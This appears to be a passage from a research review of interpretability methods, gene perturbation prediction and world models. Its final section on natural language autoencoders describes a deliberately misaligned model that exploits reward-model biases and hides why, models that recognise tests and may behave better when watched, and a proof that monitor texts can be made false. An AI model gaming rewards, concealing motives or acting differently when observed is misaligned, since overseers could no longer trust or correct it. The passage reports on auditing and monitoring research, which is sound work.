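- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from actual inputs, the kind researchers use in practice. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable for language models. They prove that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost always holds for randomly initialised transformers, the standard type of language model.

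The main idea is that an activation identifies its input completely. After a swap, the new coordinates combine values from two inputs, usually in a way that no single input produces. An unrestricted map can turn each combination into an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, so the perfect score is not evidence of how the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

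They also tested whether training finds such maps. One small network had to decide whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With a flexible nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer appeared to show where the network stored its variables. Nonlinear maps reached over 80 percent accuracy even on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50 percent.

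The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. Among the Pythia language models tested, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, so the problem can arise even when the theorem's fifth assumption is false.

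These maps passed tests on ordinary held-out sentences but failed when the sentences used names absent from training. The accuracy of rotations tracked the 410-million-parameter model's own more closely, though it was sometimes higher. The dilemma in the title is that restricting the map to linear functions makes failure possible, but some networks seem to store information nonlinearly. The theory does not specify how much flexibility to allow.

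### Many explanations of one small network

Rival explanations can also arise from sources other than flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of logic gates compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They asked which combination the network uses and which neurons compute it.

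One strategy is to find a circuit first, meaning a subset of the network's neurons and connections. Méloux and colleagues called a circuit perfect if it still computed XOR after they removed everything else. They found 85 perfect circuits and, on average, about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations.

The other strategy, which DAS follows, starts with an algorithm. They tried two algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's inner variables. After discarding redundant matches, they had 159 with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They only chose groups of neurons and decided which activations counted as 0 or 1, without using a flexible map.

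The problem worsened as the networks grew. When the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm strategy. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had only one match between algorithm and neurons, and none had only one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

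These totals overstate how many different algorithms fit, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two places as two explanations. They also acknowledge that language models may behave differently from toy networks. But both XOR algorithms passed the strictest test in use, so a perfect score did not identify which one the network runs. Preferring the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

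### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that linear maps don't always rule out absurd algorithms. Its example is the false rule that a feminine subject takes a plural verb, as in "the woman are".

An activation with two coordinates shows how this rule can pass. One coordinate, g, is the subject's gender (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman"), and the other, n, is its grammatical number (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). The network chooses the verb from n alone. An invertible linear change gives new coordinates, g and n − g, for the same activation. For "man", these are −1 and 0. Copying g from "woman" and leaving the other coordinate at 0 gives g = 1 and therefore n = 1, so the network produces a plural verb. The reverse swap produces a singular verb. Every swap confirms the false rule, because changing g while holding n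 − g fixed changes n by the same amount.

*Parasite Features* proves that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly, another controls the output, and the gaps between groups of activations are large enough compared with the spread within them. The two directions can be unrelated in the network's normal operation. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In the example, the best rotation would move n only from −1 to 0, the border between singular and plural.

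The experiments used a rotation followed by a free linear map on just two coordinates. In the language model Pythia-1B, the gender rule worked much better with this combination than with a rotation alone. That rule is implausible, but the same thing happened with a plausible one, that a language model adding two-digit numbers uses a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone did not find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible combination did.

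The two dimensions the map had found did not seem necessary for addition. Removing them reduced the model's accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1 percent on average. This is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The researchers could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, so the signal is a poor candidate for the network's carrying mechanism.

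### When a part has more effect than the whole

Even a single direction and an ordinary rotation can produce an effect that the network itself does not. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the effects of swapping a learned direction and copying the whole activation from the source. Copying the whole activation involves no learning and transfers whatever the network computed at that location.

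Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. The effect of a swap along a direction d of length 1 is approximately

(w · d)(d · Δ)

For a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of the whole swap. Suppose the inputs differ only in the first coordinate and the output depends only on the second, so that Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1). The whole swap has no effect, but the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of ½ and the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, an effect of −½. A method that rewards large effects will pick the first diagonal and leave out the second.

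The usual DAS loss, cross-entropy, favors large effects because it keeps falling as the desired output becomes more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS with this loss on 90 tasks and fourteen language models, beginning with the last activation before the output. Copying that whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, copying along some direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation. DAS exceeded the whole-activation effect in 1,096 of these, and its median effect was between 1.64 and 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the whole-activation effect, its effect was typically within about 3 percent of that target.

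They then mapped the inside of six smaller models. The direction learned by DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. For example, in one movie review, copying the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 produced 9 percent of the effect of changing the input, while the learned direction produced 86 percent. At 4,300 sites, the learned direction changed the output although copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 percent of the effect of changing the input.

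Much of the excess came through attention, which determines how much each position in a text draws on the others in a transformer. When the researchers held the attention weights at their original values, 58 percent of the excess disappeared, while the whole swap kept 90 percent of its effect. The learned directions were apparently shifting attention to positions that would normally receive little of it.

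A large excess could also occur when the first feature's effect is real, if the activation contains a second feature that works against it. Copying the whole activation would then hide the first feature's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this on grammar tasks where the original pairs changed both the subject's number and the noun itself. The excess was about the same on new pairs that changed only the number. Changing only the noun had no effect on average, so the noun change was not cancelling the effect of the number change.

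This changes what some published rankings mean. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks, DAS's median score was two to three times that of copying the whole activation. DAS is trained to produce larger effects, which is enough to explain its lead, so the scores don't show that it isolates the relevant variable better.

### Activations that the network never produces

An edit can also put the network into a state that no real input would cause. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that swapping coordinates between points will eventually produce a point outside the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. In language models, they found that DAS, sparse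 autoencoder reconstructions and patching with average differences all shifted activations more than normal variation would explain.

Some of these shifts are harmless, such as a move along a direction that has no effect on the next layer. Others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. In a small example by Grant and colleagues, a network recognises class A through either of two hidden units, and a third unit stays at zero for every natural input. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to one example of class B changes the answer to A, but only because the third unit switches on. A researcher who saw only the answer would think the edit had used the normal mechanism. In an extended version of the network, the same edit looks correct in some contexts and produces an unrelated class C in others.

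Whether this matters depends on the claim. An unnatural activation can reveal a pathway that has some effect, but it can still mislead about which pathway the network normally uses. Grant and colleagues drew this distinction at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

Their remedy adds a penalty to DAS. The researcher averages natural activations from inputs that already have the variable values a swap is meant to produce, then penalises the edited activation for its distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the measured shift from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 percent. The resulting maps also worked better on groups of classes not used to train them.

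The penalty reduces all shifts, including harmless ones. The transfer results come only from simple synthetic tasks. Grant and colleagues note that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the shift is smaller, and they have no general way to recognise harmful shifts.

### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DAS results help predict when an unedited Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. If DAS found only artefacts of its own training, its results should be of little use for this. The tests used five tasks and ten changes to the inputs, such as spelling errors, rephrased prompts and names from another language.

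In one task, the model decides whether a price lies between two bounds. The proposed algorithm compares the price with each bound and combines the results. The researchers used DAS on familiar inputs to find where the model stores the algorithm's variables. For each new input, they copied the stored value into several familiar inputs that the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the outputs changed as the algorithm implies. If the outputs did, the researchers predicted that the model's answer to the new input was correct.

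This method gave the best predictions for eight of the ten changes and improved the average score by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. The score is the probability that a random correct answer ranks above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. When another currency symbol replaced the dollar signs in the price task, the method scored 0.856, compared with 0.631 for the model's confidence and 0.627 for a classifier trained on the activation at the last position of the prompt. On familiar prices, the classifier scored higher than the causal method, 0.955 against 0.907. Many features predicted correctness on familiar inputs, but the few that still did on unfamiliar inputs were mostly those with causal effects.

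The result is good evidence that DAS often finds something the network uses, because an overfitted map would be unlikely to predict errors on such different inputs. But Huang and colleagues used algorithms that earlier researchers had checked, and the method was weaker where they knew only part of the mechanism. For example, with longer prompts in an instruction-following task, it scored 0.860, while the model's confidence scored 0.931.

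Higher interchange intervention accuracy generally went with better predictions, but this relationship did not hold as accuracy approached 100 percent. Some early-layer activations had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing between locations with similar accuracy by how well they predict errors.

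### What a restriction on the map would have to do

A useful restriction has to exclude maps that create the predicted effect themselves, while still allowing maps that match how the network stores its variables. Limiting the map to linear functions fails the first requirement in the gender example, and may fail the second if the network stores a variable nonlinearly. The identifiability theorems of 2022 to 2025 similarly excluded rival codes through assumptions about how latent variables mix and which mechanisms an intervention changes. For a trained network, the corresponding assumption would be about how the network encodes information, and would need evidence other than the success of the swaps.

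Zaghw and colleagues address a narrower problem. Their theorem about editing whole blocks assumes a correct abstraction and specifies which changes of coordinates preserve it. It can show that two maps are equivalent, but it doesn't help a researcher decide whether the first map was right.

Some restrictions could instead apply to what the map does. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose requiring that an effect be one the network itself produces at that site. This would catch the false gender rule, because copying the whole activation of "woman" into the sentence about a man leaves the verb singular. But it would not settle the addition example, where copying the whole activation gives the source's own sum, 15, while the algorithm predicts 14. Comparing the effect of copying part of an activation with the effect of copying all of it works best when the expected answer is the source's answer.

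Keeping edits within the natural range would not be enough either. In the gender example, the false map turns the activation for "man" into g = 1 and n = 1, which is exactly the activation for "women". The penalty of Grant and colleagues would penalize this edit because it compares the edited activation with the average for "woman", where n = −1. But to use it, the researcher has to know which natural inputs have the intended values of all the relevant variables, which is easy for gender and number but much harder for a variable that the researcher only suspects the network computes.

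## 2024 to 2026: generative models tested on gene perturbations and planetary motion

Researchers have tested whether models trained to fill in or continue data have learned what causes what, using two cases where the right answer can be known without looking inside the model. Biologists can switch on a gene and measure how the rest of the cell responds, and physicists know the law that keeps planets in orbit. Claims about variables inside a network are harder to check, because nobody knows beforehand which variables the network uses.

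### Filling in gene readings

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in a cell by counting the gene's RNA copies, which gives a list of thousands of numbers per cell. Single-cell foundation models, such as scGPT and scFoundation, train on millions of these lists. Typically, the model learns to predict hidden gene readings from the cell's other readings.

This is reconstruction of mostly observational data, so it leaves open which genes control which.

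In a gene perturbation experiment, biologists intervene on cells by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene. They then sequence the cells and compare them with untreated ones. An assay called Perturb-seq does this for many genes in one pool of cells. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced a neural network to predict the results of such experiments. The paper used two Perturb-seq screens, one with 1,092 perturbations and the other with 1,543, and each screen covered more than 170,000 cells.

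### Adding two effects together

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models, GEARS and CPA. One task was to predict what happens when two genes become more active at once. The data covered 100 genes perturbed individually and 124 perturbed pairs. They trained the models on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with five random splits.

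They compared the models with an "additive" baseline, which simply adds the two separate effects:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

Here y₀ is the average expression in untreated cells, on a logarithmic scale, and y_A and y_B are the averages after perturbing each gene alone. The baseline uses no data on paired perturbations. If a gene's average is 5 in untreated cells, 6 after perturbing A and 5.5 after perturbing B, the baseline predicts 6.5 after perturbing both.

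The main error measure was the distance between predicted and observed expression, √Σ(ŷ − y)², over the 1,000 most active genes. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline. The overall result was the same for other sets of genes and for a correlation-based measure.

The additive baseline can't predict genetic interactions, in which perturbing two genes together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a perturbed pair and a measured gene. None of the deep models detected them better than a baseline that always predicts no change. The no-change baseline can detect some interactions because its predictions differ most from the additive ones where the separate effects are large. The deep models mostly predicted that two effects would partly cancel. They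 rarely predicted that a pair would have a larger effect than the sum, and were seldom correct when they did.

Another task was to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that the training data had never shown perturbed. Here the main baseline was a linear model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

G describes each measured gene with a few numbers, P does the same for each perturbed gene, W contains the fitted weights, and b is the average expression across the training perturbations. A simpler baseline always predicts b. No deep model consistently beat either baseline on the three data sets. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, also reported that a simple baseline outperformed the leading deep models.

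Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review their code, so careless use of the models is less likely to explain the results. However, the team used default settings where possible and tested the models on only four data sets, all from laboratory cell lines.

### What the perturbation data added

The deep models' failure can't be attributed to reconstruction training alone. All of them had also learned from perturbation data, at least through a final layer that turned their codes into predictions. They also differed from the baselines in size and design as well as pretraining.

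The results show that training on some interventions is not enough to predict new ones. The 62 training pairs were only about 1 percent of the 4,950 possible pairs of 100 genes. The identifiability theorems of 2022 to 2025 typically require at least one intervention per latent variable, but a gene that was not perturbed in training has none. A model therefore needs other information about how that gene resembles those already perturbed.

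The linear model allows a fairer comparison of sources for this information because the researchers could change G or P and keep the rest of the method. With gene descriptions from scGPT or scFoundation, it beat the average-only baseline but didn't consistently beat the same model with descriptions computed from the perturbation training data. The only version that consistently beat everything else took P from a separate perturbation screen, which used a different cell type in two of the three tests.

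Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues conclude that pretraining on perturbations helped, while pretraining on ordinary cells added little. This is direct evidence for the value of intervention data, but the test was easier than predicting the effect of an intervention that nobody had tried. A gene could be described in P only if the other screen had perturbed it, so the model was applying what one screen had shown about an intervention to another screen.

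### Which errors should count?

Critics argued that the error measure favoured the baselines. *PerturBench* (2024) objected that several benchmarks, including an early version of the study by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, relied only on mean squared error. Suppose one perturbation raises a gene's reading by 2 and another lowers it by 2. A model that predicts no change both times has a mean squared error of 4. A model that predicts +5 and −5 has a mean squared error of 9, although only the second model distinguishes between the perturbations. Some researchers therefore use a discrimination score, which penalises models that give similar average predictions for different perturbations (*scDFM*, 2026).

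Correlation has a different weakness. If most perturbations stress cells in a similar way, the average response will correlate with nearly every individual response, so a high correlation may reflect this shared response and tell us little about what a particular gene does. *Systema*, a framework for looking beyond the shared response, found that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT across ten data sets.

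A model's score also depends on which genes are included. In a 2025 talk at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), Huber noted that noise can dominate a score over all genes, and that the most active genes are not always relevant. Scoring only the genes that changed most does not test whether a model correctly predicts which genes stay the same.

Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, found a more basic error. Many models predict one average profile per perturbation, but the scoring software requires one per cell, so it copies the prediction. A significance test treats the copies as independent measurements. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, this multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6 without adding any information. In their data, the test counted 67 percent of the predicted effects as significant, including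 some tiny ones.

This mainly distorted precision, the share of genes on a model's list of significant changes that are also on the real list. Lengthening the lists from the top 50 genes to as many as 4,000 changed which model had the best precision in 87 percent of comparisons. For squared error, correlation and another measure of overlap, the best model changed in at most a third of comparisons.

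Panagopoulos and colleagues then compared eight methods on six screens, using short lists to limit the problem. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did best overall when given information about each gene from Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions. It came second when given gene descriptions from scFoundation instead. So the random forest outperformed both the most complex models and the simple linear ones overall, and reconstruction training did produce useful descriptions of genes.

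Their four largest screens each provided roughly 1,600 to 1,900 perturbations for training. A shortage of interventions is therefore a less convincing explanation for the complex models' poor performance, although each screen still had less than a quarter as many training perturbations as measured genes. None of the eight methods was first trained on other perturbation screens, so the comparison did not test the approach that worked best for Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues.

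*Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that no design was best across all data sets and measures. Models that organised unperturbed cells well were not necessarily good at predicting perturbations. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, notes that foundation models do better on some newer measures but says "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing the measure to suit the application. For example, a model that always predicts the average response is of little use to a biologist looking for genes with unusual effects, even if its squared error is low.

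### A network that predicts orbits

The law behind planetary motion is known, whereas nobody has a complete causal model of a cell. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next position from earlier positions of the planets and their star, given at regular intervals. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that the transformer could predict positions as tokens, much as a language model predicts words.

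Next-token prediction is a generative objective because it trains the network to give high probability to the observed sequences. But it is not strictly reconstruction, because the network doesn't compress an input into a code and then rebuild it. Any failure here is therefore evidence about predictive training more generally, and only indirect evidence about autoencoders.

The predictions were excellent, explaining more than 99.99 percent of the variance in position. That doesn't show that the network had learned Newton's law, because Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from their elliptical shape before Isaac Newton explained them by a force:

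F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues looked for Newton's law in the network using what they call an inductive bias probe. They trained copies of the network further on 100 small data sets, in each of which the output was a simple function of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that matter in Newtonian mechanics. A network that already organised orbits by these quantities should generalise from the examples by making similar predictions for similar physical states. This network's predictions often differed between orbits in similar states, and were often similar for orbits in very different states.

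They also trained the network to predict the force itself and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to summarise its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the search found five different laws, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time. The force labels were therefore enough to recover the law when the method already had the right variables.

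### Could the orbits have revealed the law?

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) shows that some recordings, however long, do not determine the law. For example, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, while a spring-like force grows in proportion to distance. If both produce an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1, an object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle under either law.

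The two laws predict different motion if the object is released at rest from a distance of 2. Its initial acceleration is ¼ under gravity and 2 under the spring law. After 0.4 units of time, the predicted distances differ by about 0.138. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, an experimenter could pick the right law about 75 percent of the time from one release, and over 99 percent of the time from the average of 16 releases. Observing the circular orbit 16 times would still give only a 50 percent chance of picking the right law, because both laws predict the same orbit.

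The orbits in Vafa and colleagues' study were much more varied. Most were ellipses of different sizes and shapes, so planets passed through many distances, and the spring-like law would not fit them. The planet's mass is harder to infer, because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two labelled forces from each test orbit. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, from whose motions both masses are easier to infer. The search still found a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/exp(r). A lack of information in the data is therefore a poor explanation for the failure to learn how force depends on distance.

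### Reading the force without retraining

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that Vafa and colleagues' additional training destroyed what the test was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and trained only a linear readout of its activations. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the readout's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear readout of the raw positions. After retraining in the style of Vafa and colleagues, the correlation fell to 0.05, and the network had lost information about speed and distance.

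This is good evidence that the original activations contained information about force, but weaker evidence that the network had learned Newton's law. The readout's average error was still about 25 percent, and symbolic regression on the readout's predictions found a 1/r² term added to another expression, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses. A readout also doesn't show that the network uses the force to predict orbits, just as a classifier that finds parts of speech in BERT doesn't show that BERT relies on them. A stronger test would change the force in the activations and check whether the predicted orbit changes to match.

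The two studies also tested different things. Internò and colleagues tested whether the network contained information about force, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether it used that information when learning something new, and a network could contain the information without using it.

### Kepler or Newton from the same objective

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave the network orbits as continuous coordinates instead of a separate token for each bin. Separate tokens hide which bins are close together in space, and the original network had only partly learned this. The researchers also added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. The network still learned by predicting the next position.

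What it learned depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100, a linear readout recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the results reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. A short calculation shows why. Over a small time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

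where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long history, so it has to work out the acceleration.

The restriction suited this data set because every star had the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data the masses varied, and two positions aren't enough to calculate how strongly a star of unknown mass pulls. The network would need at least a third to estimate the acceleration.

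Since both networks learned to predict the next position, the objective alone can't explain why one represented ellipses (the Keplerian network) and the other forces (the Newtonian one). The Keplerian network, which had the longer history, made better long-range forecasts, so anyone selecting networks by prediction error would have chosen it. Liu and colleagues expect Newtonian networks to work better in situations unlike the training data, but describe this as speculation.

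### Adding physics or actions to the training

Another option is to keep next-token prediction and add a second task. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) also trained an orbit network to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along each orbit, using labels from the simulator. This improved the network's orbit forecasts, even though it did not use the angular momentum output to make them. But they warn that a more accurate readout of a physical quantity does not necessarily improve long-range forecasts.

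The extra labels provide knowledge of physics, not records of interventions. None of these orbit studies compares a network trained only on observations of planets with one also trained on what happens when something pushes them, so they can't show how much interventions would help.

Evidence from simulated robots suggests that including actions in the training data is not enough to identify causal structure. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three kinds of model that learn from actions and their results, on tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. Some controlled the pendulum well from camera images even though their internal forecasts went wrong within a few steps. The researchers then removed the parts of one such model that estimated rewards and chose actions, and planned with its forecasts alone. Its performance on the pendulum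 dropped sharply because the removed parts had been compensating for a poor model of how the pendulum moves.

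## May to October 2026: text explanations trained by reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation with a list of numbers, and researchers then have to work out what each number stands for. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids that step by describing the activation in a short English text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a similar one. NLAs are still trained to reconstruct activations, so a text could allow accurate reconstruction while being wrong about what the activation contains or does.

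### From activation to text and back

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. A language model normally converts each word of its prompt into a vector before the first layer, and here the activation replaces one of those vectors. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, and it takes the snippets as input. A learned linear map with an added constant then turns the reconstructor's final activation into an estimate of the original activation.

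Let h be the activation, scaled to length 1, z the text and R(z) the reconstructor's guess. Training minimises the average of ‖h − R(z)‖². Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − R(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

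Training did not work well when both halves started as plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer had never received an activation from the middle of the network in place of a word, and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both halves a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use to predict what came next. Claude saw the passage but not the activation, so its answers were informed guesses. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from Claude's answer. This warm start brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

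The two halves then trained together. At each step, the verbalizer wrote texts for a batch of activations, and the reconstructor was updated by ordinary regression to predict the true activations from those texts. The verbalizer was trained with reinforcement learning, because words do not change smoothly with small changes to its weights. Its reward was the negative squared reconstruction error, −‖h − R(z)‖². In the NLAs for openly available models, the verbalizer wrote several texts for the same activation, and training made the ones with higher rewards more likely.

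A Kullback–Leibler penalty also discouraged the verbalizer from moving far from how it wrote after the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the texts became garbled even as the FVE rose. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. They could not copy the input, because their texts were limited to fewer than 500 tokens and the training passages were longer.

### Changing a rhyme by editing a text

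Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the texts describe something the model uses. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had started the second line, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit several times. This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance.

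The researchers then edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and steered the model with it at the line break:

h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

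Steering with a text about mice might make the word "mouse" more likely even if the model had not been planning a rhyme. Another experiment avoided this problem. The prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's text for one token of the formula and steered with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random direction did. The edit did not add the word "odd" or any number, so it could not have worked by promoting a particular answer. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

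### Hidden motives and unspoken suspicions

The researchers also used NLAs to generate hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's texts described the user as a native Russian speaker long before the answer began, so the researchers looked for a fault in the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

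In a more controlled test, a language model acted as an auditor and investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They had trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. It had learned to exploit these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide the reason. The auditor succeeded if it discovered that exploiting these biases was the common motive for such behavior. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

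This is a clear improvement, although most audits still failed. The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained some knowledge of the invented documents, and a clue could come from those weights rather than from the activation. That may not matter to an auditor, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the activation contains.

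NLAs are also used to detect evaluation awareness, in which a model represents its situation as a test. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as aware if the NLA's text for any of those tokens referred to a test. Anthropic reports awareness in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive coding, although the model never said it suspected a test. The figure was 26 percent on a coding benchmark and less than 1 percent in real conversations that users had agreed to share for training.

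Nobody can check these figures against the model's actual beliefs, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the figures moved in the expected direction. The measure rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations whose prompts they rewrote to look more realistic. They warn that the percentages are useful only for comparisons. In one blackmail scenario, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, probably because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

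They also warn that many of the NLA's claims are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. For Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about a passage's theme were correct, compared with 28 percent about named people or things and 24 percent about other details. False claims did not become less common during training. Claims that recurred in the texts for several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading the texts for their themes and confirming any important finding by another method.

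### Swapping every rabbit for a mouse

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a high FVE gives no assurance that a text is true.

If an NLA's texts were always true, the verbalizer would write "rabbit" when the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", and the reconstructor would rebuild the activation from that word. Two changes could make the text false without affecting any reconstruction score. The first swaps "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur in the verbalizer's output. The second swaps them back before the reconstructor reads the text. The reconstructor receives the same words as before, so it produces the same activation, but anyone who reads the text between the two swaps would believe that the model is planning to write about a mouse.

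The general proof takes one line. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, and σ any reversible way of rewriting texts. The altered NLA uses σ∘V and R∘σ⁻¹, and

(R∘σ⁻¹)∘(σ∘V) = R∘V

The swap could also exchange "is helping the user" with "is deceiving the user". Even a perfect FVE therefore doesn't guarantee that a person who reads the words literally will learn the truth. This is the argument about scrambling an autoencoder's code, applied to English.

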